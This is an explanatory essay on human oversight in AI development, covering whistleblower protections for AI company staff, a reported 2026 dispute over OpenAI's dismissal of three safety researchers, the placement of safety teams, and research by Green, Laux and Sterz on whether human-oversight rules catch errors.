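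For years, employees of AI companies have asked for better ways to raise concerns. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat published in full, current and former staff asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection from retaliation.

The law now protects some workers who report problems. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law. A vendor's rater who fears that a guideline will produce bad medical advice probably meets neither condition. EU whistleblower rules also protect people who work for contractors and subcontractors. Since August 2026 they have covered breaches of the AI Act, but a poor guideline is rarely illegal.

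A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge such cases from outside. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo with NPR that reads, "We do not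 terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers give a different account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without details and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He called the stated reason a pretext.
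- Wang said that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and she said that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive concerned within minutes. They denied leaking information to the press, and argued that sudden dismissals for conduct that had been normal a month earlier would leave colleagues unsure what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. The company said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

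OpenAI gave no specifics in public (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company may have had good reasons it couldn't disclose, and safety researchers can mishandle information like anyone else. But the researchers' worry about their former colleagues doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. If staff don't know what the three did wrong, cautious ones will avoid anything that might resemble it, including legitimate conversations with an evaluator. An independent reviewer with access to the policies, dates and messages could settle much of this without publishing them.

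Reporting lines also matter. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI moved its safety team into its research organisation. According to The Next Web, the company reasons that safety staff will then influence a model from the start, not only at a final check. Critics reply that the staff will have less independence and less power to delay a product. In the podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture suggests other industries can learn from banks, which use "three lines of defence". The unit that runs a model owns its risks, a separate risk team challenges that unit, and auditors check both. An AI developer could combine the two ideas by placing some safety staff inside research and others outside it.

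### Whether oversight rules improve decisions

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring more human review can make things worse. He compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and found that people were mostly unable to do what the policies asked. They deferred to bad advice, overrode good advice and sometimes added biases of their own. The policies still made faulty systems look acceptable, and allowed agencies and vendors to shift responsibility to the frontline staff who were supposed to catch the errors.

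Green studied government decisions about individuals, such as bail, so his evidence doesn't transfer directly to AI training. But the experiments in which reviewers accepted a model's wrong answers suggest a similar weakness. Laux notes that people tend to trust a system more when told there is a human in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. A developer can therefore gain credibility from a review that catches very few errors.

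The GPT-4o case only partly supports Green. The expert testers sensed a fault that the automated tests had missed, but they had no power to stop the launch. If the company had dropped such checks on the ground that people are poor overseers, it would have had no warning.

Sterz and colleagues explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) why a capable person can still be an ineffective overseer. Overseers need enough power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, control over their own actions and the right intentions. The annotator of the antidepressant question has good intentions but doesn't know the drug and has almost no power. The release decision-maker has power but sees only an average score. Neither can oversee the answer effectively alone, and adding another annotator would not help.

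In a 2023 article on the AI Act, Laux responds to Green's problem by proposing that institutions assume overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Institutions should therefore have overseers justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide in groups, and should open their work to outside review. In the podcast, he adds that giving an overseer two sheets of instructions satisfies a checklist, but somebody has to test whether the overseer uses them as intended to know whether they work. He concedes that such testing is slow and expensive, and that businesses may not want to wait.

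Green's own proposal is closer to Laux's than his criticism might suggest. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would make it show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. The main difference is that when the evidence is poor, Laux concentrates on improving the overseers, while Green would more readily conclude that the agency shouldn't use the system.

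For AI training, both positions imply a stricter requirement than "a human reviewed it". Before relying on a layer of reviewers, the developer would plant known faults in the material they review, measure how many they catch and give the result to a named person who decides whether it is good enough. If lay annotators caught 3 of 20 dangerous tapering schedules, the person who relied on them anyway would have to answer for that choice, and it would be unfair to blame the annotators.
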